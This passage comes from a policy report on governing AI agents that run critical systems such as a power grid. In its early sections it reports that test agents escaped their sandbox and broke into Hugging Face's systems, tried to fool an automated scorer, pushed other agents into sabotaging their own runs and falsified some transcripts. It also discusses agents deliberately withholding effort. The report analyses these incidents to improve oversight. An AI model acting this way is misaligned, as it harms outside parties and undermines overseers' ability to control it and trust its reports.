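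Zero successes is a very good result, but repeated attempts at one attack are not independent. If we count each of the 72 scenarios only once, the true success rate for similar attacks could still be about 4%. Trajectory Labs also tuned its attacks against an older Claude model, and an attacker who tuned them against the current one might do better. The more general finding is that a check outside the agent stopped about two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have worked on GPT-5.6 Sol.

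### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI (2026) called it "an unprecedented cyber incident". The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to see the models' full ability and relied on an isolated environment without direct internet access.

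On 8 July, agents got onto the internet through a previously unknown flaw in a supporting service. They found login credentials that other people had accidentally exposed and used them to enter Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's reconstruction of about 17,600 actions.

According to OpenAI's August technical report, the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's live servers, took credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also used accounts on four other services. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence that the agents tampered with public models or datasets, and confirms that the company's published software was clean. OpenAI first said that the agents had obtained test solutions from Hugging Face's production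 database. According to a later correction reported in SOC Prime's *Hugging Face Breach*, network restrictions had kept the agents out of that database, and they had instead reached an internal one with five datasets related to the tests.

The damage was therefore small compared with the access the agents had. Agents with administrator-level control of a cluster could have shut down services that many companies use. Network restrictions prevented some harm, but much of the rest was avoided because the agents were looking for something else.

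OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents. They had been leaving one another messages in the supporting service since May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, but the staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July responders discovered that agents had taken administrator control of the service. OpenAI rebuilt it and resumed the cyber tests two days later. Hugging Face detected the break-in itself and announced it on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, connected the two events the next day and made its role public on 21 July.

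Hugging Face has since closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected servers and replaced the stolen credentials. It also arranged for serious alerts to reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week. OpenAI withdrew the research model that had done most of the damage, cut back network access and began to monitor its agents' written reasoning much more widely. In June, its staff had the alert and the power to stop the test, but stopping was not the default. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. A grid company could copy that rule directly.

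### Why the agents kept going

OpenAI first said that the models had been "hyperfocused" on finding solutions to the test. Three outside investigators from the AI safety groups METR and Redwood Research gave a somewhat different explanation after spending six days at OpenAI's offices. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it.

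Many of the agents had tasks that no model had ever solved. OpenAI found 198 such tasks among the test's 898, and they made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. The agents' own reasoning described the attack as out of scope and unethical, so misunderstanding does not explain why they joined. They did so because it might help the other agents cheat.

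Only a small percentage of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched joined the attack, but over 90% of the 533 active on the message board at the time quickly did. A company that judged the agents by their average would have thought them fairly safe, when most had just never encountered what triggered the others. On a power grid, every copy of an agent might encounter such a trigger during the same storm.

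Training had encouraged this kind of behaviour. In one task, an agent had to publish a post with a particular timestamp, but the website offered no way to set it. The agent took full control of the computer, changed the time and received a reward. OpenAI found that such probing became more common during one training run. A written instruction to stay within bounds then has to counteract thousands of examples in which the agent was rewarded for leaving them.

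Instructions still seem to help a great deal. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI gave agents the software and standing instructions that its customers' coding agents use, and their tendency to break into outside systems fell to less than 1% of its earlier level. This is encouraging, but OpenAI designed the experiments after it knew what to look for, and the next failure may be different.

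According to the International Bar Association, Anthropic and Meta revealed that their agents, like OpenAI's, had hacked companies during tests after someone mistakenly gave the agents internet access. Anthropic paused training in late July and built a tool that blocks apparent attempts to escape a test.

### When an agent quietly does worse work

An agent can also exceed its discretion by doing too little. Some of the agents in the Hugging Face incident put their own tasks at risk to help others cheat, which nobody at OpenAI had agreed to. Wijk and colleagues found that certain agents recruited others that had little budget left and persuaded them to run experiments that could make them fail their assigned tests. Several of the recruited agents crashed or ended their own runs, and the other agents learned more about how to fool the scorer.

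An agent's discretion over how to do a task does not include secretly deciding that the task should fail. If the agent refuses openly, a person can reconsider the task, explain it better or give it to someone else. If it passes off deliberately poor work as its best effort, the person doesn't know that the agent has already decided whether the task gets done, and still believes that decision is theirs.

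Suppose the grid company's agent has come to treat planned power cuts as harmful. When the supervisor asks for the safest order in which to cut off districts, the agent withholds effort and reports that no good order exists. A spending cap or a ban on certain commands will not catch this, because the agent has taken no forbidden action, and the supervisor has no plan to refuse. The company may wrongly conclude that the agent lacks skill and give it more training.

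The company could test for this by giving the agent the same switching problems described once as routine maintenance and once as planned power cuts. If the agent solved 90% of the problems under the first description and 80% under the second, the company would need roughly 200 independent problems under each to detect the gap reliably. The company would also have to suspect already what sort of task the agent was avoiding.

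### Counting incidents without counting actions

ITWeb reported in October 2026 that the Vienna Agentic Incidents Database listed 30 incidents since 2022, including deleted files, break-ins and interference with shutdown controls. Mynavi News' *AIエージェントのセキュリティ事案354件、実被害は127件* (2026) describes a larger archive of 354 entries, of which 127 involved confirmed harm and only 25 involved runaway agents. Other entries cover stolen passwords, research and policy news. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) found 695 relevant incidents in two general databases of AI failures.

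These totals mostly reflect what each collector decided to count. None of them gives a failure rate, which would require dividing the number of incidents by the number of actions agents took, and nobody publishes the number of actions. Thirty incidents would be a rate of one in a million if agents took 30 million actions, but one in a billion if they took 30 billion. A grid company might accept the lower rate and reject the higher one.

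Trends are also hard to interpret without knowing how much work agents did. The archive that Mynavi News describes gained 121 entries for 2025 and 232 for roughly the first nine months of 2026, an annual pace about 2.6 times as high. The rate of incidents for a given amount of work would have roughly halved if agents did five times as much work in 2026, but risen if they did only twice as much. People also looked harder for incidents after July, which may have raised the count.

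Publishing the number of actions would not be enough if reporting stayed voluntary. Aviation authorities know how many flights take off, but *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) points out that NASA's voluntary reports from pilots and others cannot show how often problems occur, because nobody knows what share of problems people report.

Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* reports that the UK AI Security Institute found unauthorised real-world activity in 10 of 122 test runs (8%) in July 2026. In one run, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and investigators found no resulting harm in any run. The institute had allowed internet access and turned off some safeguards, so 8% is not the rate for products people use. Anthropic's harm rates under manual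 and automated review are not that rate either, because they cover only flagged sessions.

### Rare and reversible, or hidden and growing?

On an optimistic reading, serious overstepping is rare and people can usually repair the damage. The worst known break-in happened in a test with safeguards turned off. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, and finds that routine monitoring could have caught all of them. Companies' fixes after incidents also seem to work, such as OpenAI's revised instructions and Anthropic's automated check.

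The point about monitoring has weakened since METR first collected its cases in early 2026. In those cases, no agent had effectively erased evidence from its records. In the Hugging Face investigation, Wijk and colleagues found small successful falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts they examined. OpenAI says the attempts it observed never affected the logs its graders and monitors see. Both statements could be true if they concern different records. A company should still keep its main log where the agent cannot write to it.

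Pessimists reply that the public record is a small sample that makes agents look better behaved than they are. METR itself cannot rule out much worse incidents that companies missed or did not report. In September, outside researchers found traces of OpenAI's agents on sites the company had not named, including a schoolteacher's chemistry wiki, where the agents had made close to 30 edits (Fortune, 2026). Digital Trends' *AI giants are probing ‘tens of thousands’ of security incidents* relays an Axios report, based on unnamed sources, that laboratories and researchers are investigating that many incidents. The figure includes both ordinary internal tests and real breaches, so it is a poor measure of harm, but it suggests that the public databases are missing a great deal.

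Pessimists also expect the problem to grow as agents receive more access and longer tasks. OpenAI's evidence supports them on task length, because agents that worked longer on ExploitGym were more likely to probe their surroundings and join the message board. An agent with more access can do more damage when it oversteps, but nobody has shown that it oversteps more often.

The optimists are probably right about everyday office and coding work, where agents are now so common that frequent serious damage would be hard to hide. But agents' actions are "mostly reversible" because agents mostly edit files, which offers little reassurance to a grid company whose agents can close circuit breakers.

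### Reporting rules that would settle it

Current disclosures come too late and give too little detail to settle the dispute. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports that the security company Manifold examined 59 public incidents and found a median of 70 days between an agent's first harmful action and disclosure. Only 24% of the disclosures fully explained the root cause, and 12% named the exact model and version.

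Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires reports of serious incidents involving high-risk systems, but the high-risk rules have been postponed to December 2027, so the duty probably has little to apply to before then. *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) criticises the draft guidelines for assuming that one system causes each incident. A report based on that assumption would have been little use for an incident involving 700 agents. In the United States, three federal agencies published voluntary practices in October 2026 that define a "control incident" as a significant action that breaches the limits on an agent's task or oversight and that no operator or attacker directed. The practices are aimed mainly at training and testing.

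A better rule would require operators of critical systems to report four things to a regulator:

- **Actions taken**, by type, with the agent's permissions and whether a person approved them.
- **Incidents**, within days, with the model version, the instruction, the limit the agent crossed and the harm.
- **Near misses**, meaning every serious action that a check or a person blocked.
- **Results of matched tests**, which compare the agent's work on similar tasks with different stated purposes, to detect withheld effort.

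Companies would still have a reason to leave things out, so an outside auditor should examine a random sample of logged actions. If 30,000 independent actions contained no overstepping, the auditor could be 95% confident that the rate was below one in 10,000. Reports of near misses should carry no penalty, or companies will stop looking for them. After a serious incident, independent investigators would need access to training data as well as logs, which METR has urged, according to The Decoder. Investigators could not have learned from the Hugging Face logs alone that training had rewarded the same behaviour.

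After two or three years of such reports, a regulator could compare agents with narrow access to agents with broad access that do similar work. If those with broad access overstep no more often per thousand high-impact actions than the others, and auditors find few unreported cases, the optimists are right. If the rate rises with access, or auditors keep finding unreported incidents, operators should start taking tools away from agents.

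## Can acceptable risk be stated as a number?

A regulator who knew exactly how often agents overstep would still have to decide what rate is acceptable. One way to decide is to set a risk threshold, a level of risk above which an activity is not allowed. Regulators of factories, nuclear plants and aircraft have used numerical thresholds for decades. The numbers measure different things, so a grid company that copied one without checking what it measures could badly misjudge its agent's risk.

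### Britain's limits and the duty behind them

The best-known limits come from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates safety at work. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) states them as one person's chance of dying in a year because of an activity. A risk above 1 in 1,000 is unacceptable for nearly all workers. The limit is 1 in 10,000 for members of the public who bear a risk for society's benefit. A risk below 1 in a million is "broadly acceptable", and HSE does not usually ask for further reductions. Risks between these levels are tolerable only if the company has made them as low as reasonably practicable.

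The limits grew out of the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station. In 1986 its chairman, Sir Frank Layfield, recommended that HSE publish guidelines on tolerable risk, and wrote that public opinion should be the basis for evaluating it. But according to the safety consultancy Risktec, HSE chose the worker limit of 1 in 1,000 because it was close to the existing risk in mining, quarrying, demolition and deep-sea fishing.

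HSE admits that the limits "rarely bite". In 1999/2000 about 1 in 14,600 workers died in mining and quarrying, and about 1 in 21,400 in construction, both far below the limit. Most of the pressure to improve comes from the legal duty to reduce risk "so far as is reasonably practicable". A company can reject a precaution only if the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, now withdrawn, explained how inspectors applied this duty to major chemical sites. An operator had to ask what more it could do, and then why it had not done it. The guidance mentioned a suggestion that a company close to the upper limit should pay up to ten times the value of the harm prevented.

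That test changes the answer in the earlier reconnection example, where a $5,000 phone call to the repair crew prevented only $1,800 of expected harm. A company required to spend up to three times the benefit would have to make the call. The individual limit could also require it, because each reconnection without a call carried a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing a worker, and anyone exposed to more than ten a year would be over the limit for workers.

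HSE has a separate criterion for accidents that kill 50 or more people at once, which it regards as intolerable if their estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. This figure came from the industrial plants at Canvey Island on the Thames, where ministers judged the risk just tolerable after improvements. HSE warns that the criterion applies directly only to major industrial sites and may not suit hazards such as a burst dam, so a grid company should use it cautiously.

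HSE sometimes acts even when the risk figure is low. In the late 1990s the public's average risk of death from gas was about 1 in 1.5 million a year, below the "broadly acceptable" line. HSE still took enforcement action, because some landlords were skipping cheap safety checks and putting their tenants at much greater risk than the average.

### The nuclear and aviation targets

In a 1986 policy statement, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set its safety goals as a share of the risks people already face. For an average person living near a plant, the risk of a prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents. The risk of fatal cancer from the plant's operation should not exceed 0.1% of the cancer risk from all other causes. If 5 in 10,000 people die in other accidents each year, the first goal limits the risk to 1 in 2 million a year.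 The statement influenced how the NRC decides whether existing plants need safety improvements, though it was not a regulation.

A goal set relative to other risks changes when those risks change. Accidental deaths in the United States have risen since 1986, largely because of drug overdoses. Read literally, the goal for reactor accidents has therefore become looser without any change in reactors. The goals also count only deaths. The Fukushima accident of 2011 forced more than 100,000 people from their homes, although few if any died from radiation. A limit for a grid agent that counted only deaths would miss most of the harm from a long blackout.

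Aviation's target for each failure condition that could cause a fatal accident is one in a billion per flight hour. Vertical's *Understanding aircraft system safety assessments* explains that in the 1970s there were about four accidents per million flight hours worldwide, of which perhaps 10% involved aircraft systems. That is four system accidents per 10 million hours, and regulators aimed for fewer than one. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, a typical large aircraft is assumed to have 100 such failure conditions, so each is allowed a hundredth of that limit, or one in a billion.

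Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculate that even a one-in-a-billion risk gives about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. They also note that the requirement excludes software faults. This exclusion matters most for anyone hoping to apply the requirement to AI agents.

| Limit | What it measures | Where the number came from |
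|---|---|---|
| **Britain, individuals:** 1 in 1,000 a year for workers, 1 in 10,000 for the public | One person's chance of death | Risks in the most dangerous trades, then a tenfold reduction for the public |
| **Britain, large accidents:** 1 in 5,000 a year | An accident at one site that kills 50 or more people | The risk ministers tolerated at Canvey Island |
| **US nuclear:** 0.1% of other risks | The risk of death for people living near a plant | A small fraction of the risks people already face |
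| **Aviation:** 1 in a billion per flight hour | One type of catastrophic failure | The accident record of the 1970s, improved and divided by 100 |

Each of these numbers was based on risks that people already lived with. AI agents have no comparable history on critical systems, so a regulator would need another way to find out what risk people will accept.

### Watching what people do and asking what they want

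In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr tried to infer acceptable risk from behaviour. He assumed that society had reached a roughly optimal balance between the risks and benefits of familiar activities by trial and error, and he compared death rates with estimates of benefit. He concluded that people accept risks about 1,000 times greater from voluntary activities, such as skiing, than from involuntary ones with the same benefit. He also found that acceptable risk rises roughly with the cube of the benefit, and that people seem to judge other risks against the death rate from disease.

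Otway and Cohen (1975) reanalyzed Starr's data in *Revealed Preferences* and found that his results depended heavily on his assumptions. When they fitted curves to the same points, risk rose with roughly the square of the benefit for voluntary activities and the sixth power for involuntary ones, though the involuntary curve was based on only three points. Starr had valued electricity at about $1,000 per person a year, but another reasonable method gave about $100. If acceptable risk rises with the cube of the benefit, that tenfold difference changes the acceptable risk by a factor of 1,000.

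Behaviour also reflects what people knew and could afford at the time. Car travel spread as cars became safer, but incomes also rose, so growing use does not prove that drivers weighed the risk and accepted it.

In a 1978 study, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and three colleagues directly asked 76 members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon and their spouses about 30 activities and technologies, from bicycles to nuclear power. Each participant rated either the risks or the benefits, then judged how much safer each activity should be, or how much riskier it could acceptably be. Participants wanted about half of the risks reduced. As in Starr's data, they judged more risk acceptable where the benefits were greater, although the relationship was weak.

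The main disagreement was over what else matters. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, in *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception*, report that Starr treated voluntariness as the key factor, while surveys found that familiarity, control, the potential for catastrophe, and whether those who bear the risk share in the benefit also mattered. Many of these qualities go together, and most of the variation could be explained by how much dread a hazard evokes and how well people understand it. Experts mostly judged risk by expected deaths per year. Laypeople could estimate deaths reasonably well when asked, but they meant something broader by "risk".

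The two methods differ partly because they measure different things. A family may live beside a chemical plant because the rent is low. Starr's method would count that as accepting the risk, but the family, if asked, might well want the plant to be ten times safer.

Surveys have their own problems. Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, repeated the 1978 study with 75 Americans recruited online. The ranking of risks had hardly changed, and dread had become more important. But participants wanted only about a quarter of the risks reduced, and the link between benefit and acceptable risk had disappeared. Oddly, participants on average wanted skiing to be at least seven times safer but found the risks of smoking and handguns about right. The two studies' samples differed, so it is hard to know how much opinion had changed.

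An agent that can cut power to a district would probably do badly on most of these qualities. Customers do not choose it, cannot control it and may not understand it, and much of the saving goes to the company. They might therefore demand a lower risk from an agent than from the relays that already cut their power. One bad failure could also provoke a response far larger than the harm it did. Slovic and colleagues cite the Three Mile Island reactor accident of 1979, which caused no immediate deaths but transformed the nuclear industry, partly because people took it as a warning of worse to come.

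Both methods can help a regulator decide which risks need a stricter limit than the death toll alone would suggest, but neither produces a number the regulator could copy straight into a rule. Whose preferences should count is a separate question.

### An agent that takes 100,000 actions a day

Suppose the grid company's agent takes 100,000 actions a day, and each has a one in 10 million chance of causing a serious failure. The agent takes 36.5 million actions a year, so the company should expect about 3.65 serious failures a year, even though the risk per action sounds very low.

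Now suppose the regulator allows one serious failure in 10,000 years. This borrows the British limit for the public and applies it to the most vulnerable customer, someone on a home ventilator whom any serious failure would kill. Most customers would face a much lower risk. To meet the limit, the chance of failure per action must be no more than:

**1 ÷ (10,000 × 36,500,000) ≈ 2.7 in a trillion**

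The agent would have to become about 36,500 times more reliable. HSE's criterion for large accidents would be easier to meet, but not much easier if the failures are severe. At 3.65 failures a year, the agent would exceed the criterion if more than one failure in 18,250 killed 50 people.

Showing that the agent meets the limit is harder. If the true rate were exactly one serious failure in 10,000 years, the chance of going *T* years without one would be *e*<sup>−*T*/10,000</sup>. That chance falls to 5% when *T* is about 30,000, so the company would need about 30,000 years without a serious failure to be 95% confident that the rate is below the limit.

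Running many copies at once does not remove the problem. A thousand copies could complete 30,000 years of operation in 30 years. But if all of them went into service and each just met the limit, together they would have a serious failure every ten years on average. If the limit applied to all the copies together, each would have to be 1,000 times more reliable, and testing a thousand copies to that standard would again take 30,000 calendar years.

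### What software engineers found in 1993

Long before AI agents, Littlewood and Strigini asked how confident someone should be in a system if they know only that it hasn't failed so far. They concluded that after any period without failure, the system has an even chance of running for the same length of time again without failing. By the same formula, a company whose agent has run without failure for ten years can be 95% sure of only about six more months without one.

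Butler and Finelli reached a similar conclusion at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. Engineers testing one copy would wait more than a million years on average to see a failure, and with 10,000 copies running at once they would still wait 114 years.

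Fixing faults as they appear is not enough, because frequent faults show up first. Each later fault takes longer to find, and fixing it improves the system less. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and the only direct way to rule that out is another long run.

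An approval check by a second model is worth having, but the company should not multiply the two failure rates to get the combined risk, because that assumes the systems fail independently. If they did, each could fail about once in 600,000 actions and the pair would still meet the limit of 2.7 in a trillion. In experiments, however, separately written programs tended to fail on the same inputs, because some problems are hard for everyone. Two AI models trained on similar data may share even more weaknesses.

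Butler and Finelli's paper is more hopeful about systems that make decisions rarely, because simulation can run through many years' worth of those decisions quickly. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, agree that cheaper computing has made extensive simulated testing practical. Confidence in the results then depends on how accurate the simulator is and how reliably each answer is judged right or wrong.

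The grid company can therefore reduce the testing it needs by giving its agent fewer dangerous things to do. Testing all the agent's actions to the required standard would take about 1.1 trillion clean simulated actions, which would cost $11 billion at one cent each. If software or hardware ensured that only ten actions a day could cause serious harm, the company would need about 109 million tests, costing roughly $1.1 million. If the only dangerous action were an emergency power cut, needed once a year, testing it in 30,000 varied emergencies would be enough. Realistic emergencies would cost far more than a cent each to simulate, but a company could at least attempt 30,000 of them.

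The number therefore gives a strong reason to limit the agent's action-space, even if nobody can ever show that the whole agent meets it.

### Why agents are harder to test than ordinary software

These calculations assume that the chance of failure stays the same and that the tests resemble real use. An attacker breaks both assumptions. Even if a mistake appears only once in 10 million ordinary requests, an attacker who has found the request that triggers it may be able to cause it every time. Random testing measures how often that request comes up by chance, which has little to do with how often an attacker will send it.

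Frequent updates are a problem even without an attacker. If the supplier replaces the model every month, the company never has more than a month of evidence about the model it is using. It can carry over some confidence from the old version if the new one closely resembles it, but Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that engineers had no convincing way to measure how similar two pieces of software are. Similarity is probably even harder to measure between two versions of a large language model, where a small change in training can affect behaviour in unrelated tasks.

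A model used by many operators may also fail at all of them at once. Suppose 1,000 grid companies use the same agent, and each averages one serious failure every 10,000 years. If the failures are independent, one region loses power about every ten years. If they all have the same cause, all 1,000 regions lose power on the same night about once every 10,000 years. Each customer faces the same risk in both cases, so a limit on individual risk would not distinguish between them, even though the second would do far more harm. Any limit for agents needs a separate figure for failures that affect many operators at once, as HSE has for accidents that kill many people.

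### How AI developers define unacceptable risk

AI developers have mostly avoided numbers of this kind. *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), by Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung, describes the choice between risk thresholds and capability thresholds. A risk threshold might cap, in percentage points, how much a model may raise the chance of cybercriminals causing a given amount of damage. A capability threshold describes something the model can do, such as help a novice make a weapon, that would make it too dangerous without stronger safeguards.

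They considered risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds, because people ultimately care about harm, but harder to evaluate reliably. They therefore recommended that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on those for decisions. They also thought regulators should eventually set the risk thresholds.

Nuclear regulators use a similar shortcut. Deaths from a reactor accident are hard to predict, so the NRC has used a working target of about one instance of reactor core damage in 10,000 years of operation. But nuclear engineers have studied for decades how core damage leads to radiation release and then to deaths. Nobody has comparable evidence about how often a dangerous capability in an AI model leads to harm.

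Developers have largely followed the capability approach. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, revised in April 2025, defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It ties safeguards to two levels of capability. A model with "High" capability could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and one with "Critical" capability could open new ones. The definition quantifies the severity of the harm but not its likelihood. Anthropic and Google DeepMind also use capability thresholds.

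The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, officially backs this approach. The code is voluntary, and its safety chapter is for developers of the most advanced models. Developers who sign must define measurable tiers of risk based on what the model can do, and may add estimates of risk. At least one tier must be above the model's current level. Developers must explain how they use the tiers, with a safety margin, to decide whether the risk is acceptable, and must not go ahead if it isn't. The code names four risks that developers must assess, including cyberattacks and loss of control, but lets developers choose the tiers.

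California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It defines a catastrophic risk partly by whether one incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. HSE's criterion for large accidents also starts at 50 deaths, but it adds a maximum frequency. SB 53's definition refers only to a "foreseeable and material risk", so two developers could agree on every fact about a model and still disagree about whether its risk qualifies.

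None of these thresholds would help the grid company much, because they mainly concern whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe, not how often an agent makes mistakes in a particular job. A model could be well below all of them and still reconnect the wrong line once a month.

### The case for numbers

Without a number, a regulator may allow one company's agent a risk that it forbids another's and never notice. HSE's limits let people compare the risks of working in a mine and on a building site, and a similar figure would let them compare the risks of a hospital's agent and a bank's.

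Stating the risk as a number also makes the trade-off explicit. If a company wants to save $2 million a year by accepting one extra serious failure per century, its customers can debate whether that is reasonable. They have much less to debate if the company promises only "appropriate safeguards". Littlewood and Strigini also argue that people who disagree about which safety practices work best can settle it only by asking which ones lead to fewer accidents, which is a question about frequency.

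They accept that a probabilistic argument will sometimes show little reason for confidence in a system. They see this as a benefit, because it should lead people to use the system knowing the risk, publicly set a less demanding target, or not use the system.

### The case for procedural standards

Critics reply that a precise number can rest on guesswork. Nobody can measure a risk of 2.7 in a trillion, and a company under pressure to produce that figure may choose assumptions that lead to it. Littlewood and Strigini report that some respected engineers oppose putting such figures on design faults because doing so tempts people to deceive themselves.

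Companies can also manipulate a number by choosing what to divide by. If only ten of an agent's 100,000 daily actions could cause serious harm, dividing by all 100,000 instead of those ten makes the failure rate look 10,000 times lower. A company could also split one agent into ten and claim the full risk allowance for each. Even a unit chosen honestly can hide when the risk is highest. *AC 25.1309-1B*, current guidance from the American aviation regulator, the FAA, uses an average probability per flight hour, although the danger is greatest during take-off and landing. An average over the year would similarly hide an agent's performance in storms.

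Well-founded limits can be misused too. In *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues criticise how hazardous industries use HSE's criteria. HSE describes the criteria as guidelines to be interpreted with common sense.

A procedural standard avoids these problems by requiring companies to do specific work that an inspector can check, such as attack testing, independent review and testing an off-switch. Aviation largely treats software this way. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, an international safety standard, recommends statistical testing but acknowledges that extremely high reliability is hard to demonstrate.

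A company can follow every required procedure and still have an unsafe agent. In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini found that engineers who used IEC 61508 could not agree on what following its recommended practices proved about a system's reliability. Companies can also come to treat procedures as boxes to tick, with no reason to find out which ones prevent accidents.

Britain combines the two approaches, and operators of agents probably should too. HSE expects companies to follow established good practice whatever their risk estimates show, and uses the numbers to decide how much more they must do. The grid company's numbers are most credible for simple parts, such as a lock or a cap on power cuts, which engineers can test thoroughly. The agent itself needs procedural standards, and the company should assume that the agent will sometimes fail.

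### The data that would settle it

Whether numerical risk limits deserve a larger role depends on whether people can estimate the risk reliably. A regulator could test this by giving five independent teams the same agent, tools and simulated grid, and asking each to estimate the chance of serious failure per high-impact action. If their estimates differed by a factor of 1,000, a legal limit would mostly favor the company that hired the most optimistic team.

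Agreement would not be enough, because all five could make the same mistake. Operators should also register their estimates before an agent goes into service and report what happens afterwards, including the number of high-impact actions, which nobody currently publishes. Separate records for storms, attacks and the weeks after a model update would show which conditions make the estimates inaccurate.

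The regulator could then compare operators who must meet a numerical limit with similar operators who must follow a procedural standard. Suppose one group has one failure per million high-impact actions and the other has two. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, the regulator would need about 23 million actions in each group, which would produce roughly 70 failures in total. That many serious failures would be unacceptable, so the study should instead count dangerous commands that an independent device blocked before they reached the equipment.

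If the estimates came within a factor of ten of the observed rates, including during storms and after updates, a regulator could reasonably put a number in an operator's licence. If the estimates were usually at least 100 times too low, the regulator should instead require good practice and physical limits, and should not accept a low estimate as a reason to relax either.

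## Who is entitled to decide?

Before a regulator can write a risk limit into a grid company's licence, someone has to choose it. Tests can show how often an agent fails, but not whether people on home ventilators should bear that risk so that everyone's bills are slightly lower. Six groups have a serious claim to make such choices.

### The case for each candidate

The firm that uses the agent knows its own lines, crews and customers, and it can change a permission in an afternoon. Its claim to decide is strongest when it would bear most of the loss from a mistake, such as a spoiled planning document. The claim is much weaker for cutting power, because most of the loss would fall on other people.

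The developer can find faults in a model that no customer could, and correct them for every customer at once. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that AI's risks depend heavily on the choices of the people who build it and the societies that govern it. But a developer that sells one model to banks, hospitals and utilities doesn't know the details of each customer's systems, such as which breaker feeds which hospital.

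In technical standards bodies, engineers from rival companies agree on how to do things that work only if everyone does them the same way, such as how an agent proves its identity to another company's system. They can usually revise a standard faster than a legislature can amend a law. Sending an engineer to two years of committee meetings is expensive, though, so large suppliers tend to have more influence than small customers.

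Sector regulators know the industry and can inspect it. In American electricity they share the work with a standards body. After the 2003 blackout, Congress made reliability standards for the main transmission grid mandatory. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation drafts them, and a federal commission approves them or sends them back. Each draft needs a two-thirds majority in a vote weighted across ten segments. One segment represents small electricity users, so customers have a formal but small say.

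A legislature has the best claim to decide who should gain and who should lose, because it can compel companies that would never volunteer, and voters can remove its members. But it is too slow and too removed from daily operations to write rules for individual circuit breakers.

The people who bear the risk, including repair crews and customers, have the simplest claim to a say, because nobody asked them whether they accepted that risk. They also know things that engineers may not, such as how long the battery on an old ventilator really lasts. But they are scattered, and most will not know that an agent is involved.

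### Companies make most of the decisions now

The main American effort on agent standards lets industry lead. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), launched it in February 2026. According to NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), the institute will write voluntary guidelines to inform industry-led standards, encourage open protocols that let agents work together, and research how agents can prove their identity.

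NIST began by asking for comments. It accepted answers to questions about agent security until 9 March, registrations for listening sessions on particular sectors until 20 March, and comments on a paper about agents' identity and authorisation until 2 April. In October three federal agencies published the voluntary practices on "control incidents", in which agents breach their limits. A grid company can legally ignore all of this, and few of its household customers are likely to have answered NIST's technical questions about agent security.

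There is a reasonable case for involving companies in setting the rules. Panellists quoted in Digital Watch's *Agentic AI in Focus Opportunities Risks and Governance* preferred voluntary standards, reached by consensus, to regulation from above. Singapore's IMDA revised its framework after feedback from more than 60 companies, which supplied practical cases that officials were unlikely to think of themselves, such as the Dayos ticketing agent. But a company can only report how its agent performs, and cannot consent to a risk on its customers' behalf.

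The US government's agreement with developers is also voluntary. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of protection for the most advanced models: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee that receives the reports. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and suggested that about ten people would oversee it. The signatories left open whether the steps should later become law.

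The accord covers how developers control their own models. A developer could follow every step while one of its customers gave an agent control of every breaker in a city.

### State laws and China's rules

Some governments have gone beyond voluntary measures. Montana's Right to Compute Act of 2025 mainly limits the state, which may restrict private use of computing only where necessary for a compelling public interest. But it also requires a company whose AI system controls critical infrastructure to write a reasonable risk management policy. The company must consider NIST's general framework for AI risk or another recognised one, but it can write the policy after deploying the system.

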